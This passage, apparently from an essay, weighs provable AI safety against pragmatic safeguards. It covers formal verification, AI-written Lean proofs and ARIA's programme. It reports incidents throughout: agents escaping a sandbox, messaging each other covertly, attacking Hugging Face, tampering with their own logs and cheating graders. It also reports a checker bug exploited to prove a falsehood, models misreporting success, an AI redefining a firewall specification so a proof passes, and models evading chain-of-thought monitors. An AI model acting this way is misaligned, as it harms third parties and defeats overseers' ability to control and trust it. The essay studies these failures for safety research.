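Choosing how much detail to model can be difficult even without an opponent. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro presented the accident as a case for guaranteed designs. Someone asked how to prove that a ship would not lose power. In a circuit diagram the power supply never fails, so the proof is trivial and worthless, while a model of the ship at the level of basic physics would be impossible to use. Omohundro conceded that proofs cannot prevent physical failures in general,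 but said they can put accurate limits on the probability of failure and on the damage it causes.

A failure of this kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped through the service that supplied software packages, the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Kang and Kim explain that OpenAI had tested the service as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A correct proof based on the same understanding of the service would not have prevented the escape.

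No proof can show that a model fits the world, because checking the fit requires observing the world. Engineers have to do this by inspection and experiment, and repeat it for each system they deploy. Hatfield-Dodds therefore complains that the three-part design of world model, specification and verifier moves the problem without solving it. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. This undersells the design a little, since an explicit model at least gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. The people who validated OpenAI's sandbox, for example, might have benefited from writing down everything the package service could do.

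By the end of his exchange with the critics, Omohundro was defending a more modest goal than provably safe AGI, which was mainly to protect computers, networks and machines against attack by AI. One participant thought this would be a useful supplement, but noted that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called that problem potentially huge, and his plans for a secure world require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. Getting everyone to use it would be a political task, which can't be accomplished by proof.

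### The installed system may differ from the proved one

A compiler translates a program into instructions, which a chip carries out. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the original program guarantees little about what the chip does. Engineers can extend the proof to lower layers of software, and researchers have verified both a realistic compiler and the core of an operating system. But the chip itself can also have flaws, such as Sinkclose, which researchers disclosed in 2024 and which affects AMD processors dating back to 2006. Chip designers use formal verification, but one commenting on Dickson's essay said that they can still apply it only to small parts of a design and must test the rest.

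The tank's valve might stick open, or its sensor might keep reporting 80 litres. The proof assumed that neither would happen. A second sensor, an overflow pipe, or a proof that allowed for one faulty reading would help, but every such proof must still assume something about how the parts behave.

A proof about a neural network can be wrong about the running system if it treats the network's numbers as exact. Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model, with a few billion numbers, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle.

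Omohundro agrees that directly verifying the networks behind today's leading models is unlikely to be practical, so he puts the proof into a gatekeeper outside the network. This avoids the problem of the network's size if every route the network could act through passes through the gatekeeper, but in the July 2026 sandbox one route did not.

### The proof or its premises may be wrong

Proof assistants make mistakes in reasoning rare, but they are programs and can have bugs. Kang and Kim report that a 2026 release of Lean fixed a bug in its proof checker that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later release fixed three more, after OpenAI had used AI to search for weaknesses. An OpenAI agent used one of these three bugs to build two working exploits that "proved" a falsehood. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so an AI that knew of such a bug could obtain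 a certificate of safety for any program.

People can defend against this by keeping the checker small and by running the same proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. They can also prove the checker correct, though that proof needs a checker as well. These precautions matter more when an AI has a reason to cheat. In the July incident, the agents attacked the software that graded their work before they attacked anything else.

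The axioms have to be trustworthy too. If they prove that a program never breaks a rule, their consistency is enough to make that conclusion true. An unsafe program would break the rule on some input after finitely many steps. The axioms can reproduce any finite run of a program, so they would prove that it breaks the rule. If they also proved the program safe, they would be inconsistent. The axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so a small doubt remains in principle, but it is the same for every proof, and mathematicians have been looking for contradictions for a century.

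Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a way to allow for all these errors in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose someone presents an argument that the risk of a disaster is very small. The total probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed),

where the upright bar means "given that". Suppose a proof puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a flaw, and the risk is one in ten if it does. Then

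P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001.

The total risk is about one in ten thousand, 100,000 times the figure in the proof. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the proof's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

"Flawed" here has to include every failure discussed so far, such as a specification that omits a harm or a model that omits a channel. Nobody has measured how often arguments about advanced AI are flawed in this sense, and one in a thousand is probably optimistic for a new kind of system. The formula still shows where effort reduces the risk. If reviewers halve the chance of a flaw, they halve the total. If a separate monitor would stop nine in ten of the disasters that a flawed argument lets through, the total falls to about one in 100,000.

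A second proof, like a second safeguard, protects only against errors it does not share with the first. If two teams write independent proofs in different proof assistants, they almost eliminate the risk from bugs in the checkers, but if both proofs use the same model, anything it omits will be missing from both.

### Limits of principle and limits of engineering

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an AI safety research agenda by scientists from several countries, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems will behave. Nothing in the work of 2026 overturns that conclusion. The new impossibility results apply to procedures that must work for every program, so they do not rule out such assurance in the future, but no one has found a practical way to verify a leading system directly. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which will help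 with software that has an exact specification, but a proof still depends on a good specification and a good model of the system. The July breach also supports the conclusion, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and was still wrong about what its agents could do.

Mathematics cannot establish whether a specification expresses what people mean or whether a model matches the world. This is the serious limit in principle on proofs of safety, and more computing power will not change it, even if AI helps people find omissions. Undecidability is also a limit in principle, but designers can live with it by running only systems that come with a proof. A third limit, the inability to prove one's own axioms consistent, is harmless in practice.

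Bugs in checkers and compilers, faulty chips and the size of neural networks are engineering problems, and people already know how to reduce several of them. The gap between a specification or model and what it is meant to capture is also partly an engineering problem. This gap can be very small for a water tank or a list of approved DNA sequences, but it is enormous for an AI that may talk to anyone about anything. People have to measure it from outside the proof, through inspection, experiments and monitoring, which are the methods of Plan B.

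## What machine-written proofs make cheaper

The labour of writing proofs has shrunk more than any other engineering problem facing Plan A. Experts once had to write large proofs almost entirely by hand, which was one of the main reasons to think a provably safe design would arrive too late. AI systems can now do most of the writing, at least when someone has stated exactly what to prove.

### What proofs cost when people wrote them

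*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that decides what memory and devices every other program may use. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that this code behaves as its specification requires takes about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. When the seL4 team later added a single feature, updating the proof took about a person-year.

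The figures for CompCert, a verified compiler for C, are similar. Of its 42,000 lines, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the relevant languages mean, and 32,000 are proof.

Alastair Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015. He then turned to testing programs with random inputs, because he could not get proofs to work for software as large as companies use. One difficulty is that the length of a proof seems to rise with the square of the length of the statement, according to a study of seL4 and other large projects. If so, a statement ten times as long as seL4's would need about 16.5 million lines of proof. It is also hard to know how much work remains, because a minor result may turn out to need an extra assumption, which people then have to carry through every theorem that depends on it.

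Programs also change. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it were sure to stay the same. But they saw no reason to expect the next version of a real program to be any easier to verify.

Tools that automate more of the proof leave less to write by hand, but they are fragile. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, programmers state in the code what should be true at each point, and a solver tries to prove it. Just renaming a variable can make the solver fail. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business reported that this problem got worse as their program grew, until it delayed releases.

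### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. The version he published in 1995 takes 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write the proof in Lean, which people expected to take years.

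In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written a complete Lean proof in eleven days. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. About 2.5 million of those lines are boilerplate generated by software. The final theorem depends on 29,511 intermediate theorems, which use about 533,000 smaller results.

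The first attempts failed because the dozens of copies of Claude working in parallel lost track of the state of the project after some early success and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded once the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had developed with his group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which each agent could use to choose what to prove next without remembering the whole project. Every statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse one another's results.

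Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. The AI agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, and they finished it that evening.

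Lean checked the finished proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps to fill in later. Two other programs checked it independently, and one confirmed that the final statement is the same as Mathlib's statement of the theorem. These checks matter far more than how well the agents reasoned. Nobody has to read the 29,511 intermediate theorems to believe the last one, because a false intermediate theorem would have had no valid proof. A badly chosen intermediate definition would also be harmless, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers.

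Anthropic is describing its own product, and outsiders have only its account of how little people helped. But the proof is public, so anyone can rerun the checks. Buzzard, who saw the proof before the announcement, said it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

The task suited Claude in some ways. Wiles had found the argument three decades earlier, and Claude followed a simpler account that other mathematicians had since written. It also adapted 106 files from earlier Lean projects, including Buzzard's. Still, writing out every step had been the laborious part of formal proof, and Claude wrote more than a million lines a day. The run was not cheap, since it consumed about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers formalised a theorem about sums of three prime numbers in three days, using three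 ordinary consumer subscriptions.

### From mathematics to software

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects wrong ones, so a mistake wastes only computing time. Donaldson noticed a marked improvement with the models of late 2025, when he used one to prove a sizeable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before. He also cites growing evidence that models can repair proofs after a program changes. If that holds for large systems, the argument from 1979 is much weaker.

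He expects less change in methods that prove a program safe by automatically exploring all the states it can reach. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components, and even a clever AI model cannot reduce that number. At best, AI can help with fragile solvers, for example by adjusting their settings until a proof that used to work succeeds again.

In CompCert, for example, an AI could write the 32,000 lines of proof. It could also write the 6,000-line compiler, because the proof would expose any mistakes. People would still have to understand the 4,000 lines that define what programs mean, since the proof establishes only that the compiler respects those definitions. Having to read only about a tenth of the whole would save people an enormous amount of work, but they must be able to write that tenth, which they can for a compiler.

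The evidence for ordinary software is thinner than for mathematics. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that AI has made verification both practical and essential to productive work, because a checker makes code written at AI's speed usable. A single specialist in formal methods carried out the project, and he or she does not claim that it would go as well for others. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, but at the time it was still used mostly in research projects.

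A smaller test involves widely used code. WireGuard is a program for encrypted connections over the internet, and its "handshake" is the opening exchange in which two computers identify each other and agree on keys. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the software company's attempt to prove that the roughly 1,200 lines of code that perform this handshake in the Linux kernel follow the protocol and never read or write memory incorrectly. RAND, an American research organisation, conceived and funded the project to find out whether AI-assisted verification works at commercial speed.

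The 1,200 lines of WireGuard code are still a stress test, even after 13 million lines of mathematics, because WireGuard's developers wrote the code to run fast inside Linux, not to make a proof easy. Somebody also has to describe the relevant parts of Linux precisely before any proof can begin, a step that Fermat's equation doesn't require.

Separate proofs also have to fit together. Galois complains in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that there are dozens of incompatible definitions of what a C program means. If one team proves a program correct under one definition and another team proves the compiler correct under a different one, their results don't combine into a guarantee about the running machine, even though neither team has made a mistake. AI may help translate between the definitions, but it will also help people produce more proofs that don't fit together.

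When AI can write proofs with little effort, the specification becomes the most likely place for a mistake, particularly if AI writes that too. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that a firewall blocks all traffic from unlisted addresses. The AI cannot find a proof because the firewall mishandles messages that arrive in fragments. It then defines "traffic" as complete messages only, and the proof succeeds. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the firewall still lets attackers in. An AI could do this without intending any harm if its training rewarded it for finished proofs.

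Testing a specification can uncover such errors. Donaldson and his colleagues tested the rules of two languages for programming graphics chips by having software generate every small example that fitted their model of the rules. They found mistakes in the official rules, and every mistake appeared in a fairly small example. This is reassuring for programming languages, but a rule against harming people would be harder to test this way, because someone would have to judge each example.

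### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the British agency that funds the gatekeeper programme, changed its plans because AI was improving so quickly. The original programme had three parts: building the mathematical tools, training specialised AI systems to use them, and applying the results to problems such as running an electricity grid.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the second part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same pattern. He now expected the general models that companies were already building to soon have, "by default", many of the abilities planned for the specialised systems. He told colleagues that he would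 probably select none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead. ARIA widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, computer chips and groups of AI agents. It also planned to publish them openly, partly so that AI companies could train models with them. Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

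The run on Fermat's Last Theorem supports his bet. Only nine months after the decision, a general-purpose model wrote the longest Lean proof yet, and no public agency had to pay for a specialised model. But the gatekeeper also needs good models of the world and controllers simple enough to verify, and the Fermat proof is little evidence that AI can supply those. The bet also makes a safety programme depend on rapid AI progress, which is the reason safety is urgent.

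The second reason, which ARIA gave in May 2026 in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is that timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. This affects the programme's purpose more than easier proofs do, because a safe electricity grid does nothing about an unsafe AI elsewhere unless governments and companies agree to use gatekeepers. ARIA therefore decided to concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

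Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where AI allows more people to mount sophisticated attacks. An earlier programme at DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, had shown that verification can help. Expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a helicopter, that ran on verified components such as seL4, and the components withstood the attacks. Extending such proofs to larger systems required too much labour, but AI may now reduce it.

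ARIA still hopes to move on from software to its original applications in energy, transport and medical devices, and it still wants controllers with a monitor and a verified backup. But the programme ends in late 2027, and until then most of its value will come from using Plan A's mathematics to defend ordinary systems, which is a Plan B goal.

The revised thesis also acknowledges that once AI writes the proofs, people will have to put most of their trust in specifications and assumptions. Part of the tools budget therefore funds ways to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. ARIA's invitation to cybersecurity researchers includes the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is true if the proof checker is sound and people understand the specification. But the thesis lists as an open question how much the programme still depends on the helping AI being reliable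 and well-intentioned, and the programme plans to watch whether leading models remain steerable through 2030.

### Correct software and trustworthy networks

ARIA's cybersecurity money also supports Keystone, a project by Donaldson and colleagues to verify the software that runs language models for customers. A language model is specified exactly by a function *f*(*w*, *x*), where *w* is all the numbers in the trained network and *x* is the text so far. The next token follows from the function's output. Companies use many shortcuts to compute this function faster and to serve many customers on one chip. Keystone aims to prove that the result still equals *f*(*w*, *x*) for every *x*. The team also worries about attacks that shut the service down and faults that let one customer see another's queries.

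This would be valuable, but it would not show that the model is safe to use. If training has produced a network that deceives people, correct software will run it faithfully. A proof of benevolence would have to establish that the outputs *f*(*w*, *x*) have good consequences whenever people or programs act on them. Nobody can write this statement precisely, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which was easy to state but hard to prove. Even if someone could, a trained network has no design for a proof to follow.

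For now, the lower cost of proofs weakens one argument against Plan A. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argued that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth so much money that several would already exist if such proofs were remotely practical. At the time, one possible explanation for their absence was that people could not afford the labour. That explanation is becoming less plausible, so if drones still lack such proofs in a few years, the likeliest reason will be that nobody can describe wind, worn motors and birds well enough.

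### Verifying the systems around AI

Companies can immediately use cheaper proofs to verify the computers and networks that contain an AI. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. One author co-founded a company whose products the recommendation could help sell, though RAND had reviewers with no financial interest check for bias.

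The agenda's case for verification starts from the fact that people can watch only a small share of what large numbers of fast AI agents do. Companies could have other AIs review the agents' actions, but models trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots. A proof about the network does not depend on an AI's judgement while the agents are running, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason and would be a useful extra safeguard under Plan B.

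One project on the agenda is a verified limit on how much data can leave a computer. Suppose, for illustration, a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, fill one terabyte and the limit is five gigabytes a day. An agent or thief would need at least 200 days to copy the model out through that connection, which gives people time to notice. The property is simple to state and requires no theory of what the agent wants.

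The limit would have done much less against the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because breaking into a computer can take very little data. A stricter rule would help more, such as one that stops anything in the sandbox from reaching an address outside a short approved list. A proof that the network enforces this rule would hold whatever requests the agents got the package service to send. The engineers would still have to think of the rule and accept the inconvenience of keeping the list short.

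Gekker and colleagues also suggest verifying the software that divides one machine into isolated parts, and the records of what agents have done, so that nobody can delete those records unnoticed. Operators could write rules such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C" and have a tool prove that the network enforces them. AI companies have an advantage when they run agents internally, because they control the whole system and need less privacy from whoever runs the data centre, so they can inspect traffic that a cloud provider would have to keep private.

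RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Another RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes buildings designed to protect trained models from the most capable state attackers. The design splits the data centre into separate areas that communicate through formally verified protocols, and it uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. The most sensitive components have as few features as possible, which makes them easier to verify, but operators would have to accept limited connections and software that they cannot freely change.

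That trade-off is hard for a company that changes its software every day. Gekker and colleagues warn that restrictions that obstruct useful work will not last, because organisations will deploy agents widely anyway. AI could ease the conflict by updating proofs as quickly as engineers change the code. It cannot remove the conflict, because an agent needs some access to be useful, and a verified boundary blocks only actions that break its rules. For example, an agent with permission to write software for a customer can put a hidden flaw in it without breaking any rule about the network.

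## The pragmatic alternatives and their record

Most of the technical work under Plan B concerns the AI agent itself rather than the boundary around it. Developers try to influence what the agent attempts and to detect when it attempts the wrong thing.

### From the ideas of 2013 to present practice

In 2013 the defenders of imperfect safeguards mainly proposed confining the AI, fitting it with tripwires and getting early AI systems to help with safety research. AI companies now run agents in sandboxes with limited permissions, use automatic monitors as tripwires, and have agents design and run safety experiments. They also work directly on the AI's behaviour, which was hard to plan for in 2013, when nobody knew what kind of program the first powerful AI would be.

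Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. A person, another AI or a short program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model learns to do what scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example of this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

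Developers test the trained model with benchmarks and audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as one that measures how often a model lies under pressure. In an audit, another AI acts out a longer scenario meant to tempt the model into misbehaving. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but a model may behave differently once it has real power, and testing this directly would be unsafe if the model is dangerous.

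Interpretability researchers try to get round this problem by reading the network's internal states. They might train a simple detector, called a probe, to tell from those states whether the model is lying. They can also alter the states to steer the model's behaviour. They are still far from being able to read a model's aims. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that Amodei estimates that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

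Monitors check a model while it works. The monitor is often another AI that reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting, and alerts people if something looks wrong. This depends on the chain of thought reflecting the reasoning that leads to the action.

A safety case puts all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Like a proof, it leads from premises to a conclusion, but many of its premises are experimental results or expert judgements, and its steps are not strictly deductive.

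### AI agents that repair other models

The best recent results for Plan B come from agents that do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could work out for themselves how to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking, unsupported claims, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals). The agents had to repair small models that anyone can download.

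For each failure, some agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. The agents could read each other's results. Another AI inspected their code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

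The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is only 43 per cent, and a single benchmark with no improvement reduces it to zero. An agent therefore could not do well by fitting its method to one test. The researchers needed this precaution because when they let agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

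According to Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved the models' mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

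Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the average human proposal closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The difference in cost, about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, is harder to discount.

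The agents were not very original. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one published technique, in which the model trains on its own better answers. But much safety research consists of getting known techniques to work, and agents can evidently do that cheaply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

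A company would eventually want its current model to help train a more capable successor. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The comparison probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced both figures. The unfinished model had also already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

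A monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts in the main study and found that agents had cheated in 39, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they tended to state their intentions in their reasoning.

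The method also needs a benchmark for agents to improve on, and there is none for failures that nobody has thought of or that are too rare for tests to find. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

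### Research that nobody can score

Some of the most important judgements in safety research cannot be scored reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people decide whether the next one is safe, and does more of the research than the last. They argue that this could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous AI even if none of the agents was trying to deceive anyone.

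One reason is that researchers can measure only substitutes for what they care about. They may know how a model did on an honesty test, but they have to judge what the result implies about a far more powerful model released into the world. Experts can get such judgements wrong for decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. A mistake like this in physics is usually harmless until someone corrects it, but researchers might discover a mistake about a dangerous AI only after the AI's release.

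Researchers also have to combine their evidence. Suppose they initially give a new model a 50 per cent chance of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The model then passes five tests that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the results are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 33. If the tests are so alike that a scheming model that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to 1 in 3. Each test on its own is equally informative in both cases, but treating the five as independent in the second case would count the same evidence five times.

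Bowkis and colleagues expect both problems to get worse when AI does the research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes and will produce more work than people can read. Current models already misreport what they have done. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29 per cent of samples.

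The agents that repaired small models worked on problems with clear scores, so their results do not answer this argument. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, from a series of essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, proposes starting with this kind of experimental work and directing it at the harder problem. Agents would run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise other AIs and detect scheming. This order is sensible, but somebody would still have to decide when the improved methods were good enough to rely on. Plan A avoids this problem wherever a proof checker can verify the work.

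### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking tests on models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face came from this group.

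Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. According to METR, the agents had already found a way to cheat that gave them the answers. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

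The agents' reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task and took part anyway. One stopped to consider whether it had permission, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

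Other parts of Plan B had failed besides the sandbox. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more frequent as the run continued. OpenAI used monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but nobody had applied them to these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also reports that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Both findings suggest ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and METR's investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

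People also missed chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

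OpenAI has since paused some training and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that these changes will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that independent researchers should examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes of such behaviour.

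### A model that is harder to watch

OpenAI is relying more on monitors while its models are becoming harder to monitor. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026, and the documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's chain of thought.

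In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that Astra could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly because it did so in tests when instructed to. This risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra is also less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Better behaviour may not make up for worse monitoring, however. Suppose a model attempts ten dangerous actions in a million tasks and the monitors catch nine. If its successor attempts five but the monitors catch only three, two get through instead of one. OpenAI's findings do not show which effect is larger in practice.

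OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped design, in which the network passes data through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. More of the work can then happen in numbers that nobody can read. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that competitors would take the technique further, until a model's reasoning was completely hidden, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Without a standard, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to a company that does not.

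Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### What a caught failure is evidence of

The shelved release is the best example of Plan B working. Tests revealed a fault before the public had the model, so OpenAI gave up a valuable product. This is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in 2013, that builders treat a tripwire as a reason to abandon a design. But the same result counts against the training, because OpenAI had tried and failed to make a model that stayed within its limits.

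The Hugging Face case is much less favourable to Plan B. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. A defender of Plan B could reply that the agents obtained only limited private data, and that OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have stopped them. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because Plan B relies on busy people to apply their safeguards consistently, including in internal tests that seem harmless, so failing to apply them counts against the plan.

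Yudkowsky's old objection to patches also applies to OpenAI's repairs. If a model learns to stop when a task is obviously impossible, it may have lost its tendency to cheat, or it may only have learned to avoid the kind of cheating that OpenAI's graders now check for. Tests that resemble the July incident will not distinguish these cases well.

The number of failures that people catch is hard to interpret by itself, because it can rise when models misbehave more or when monitors improve, and it leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Researchers can estimate how many go unnoticed by planting failures themselves. In AI control research, they have a model act as a saboteur and count how often the safeguards stop it. If monitors catch 95 of 100 planted attempts, developers can estimate that they miss roughly 5% of real ones, as long as a real saboteur would behave like the imitation. Chen and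 colleagues suggest that automated researchers could use tests like these to find stronger safeguards.

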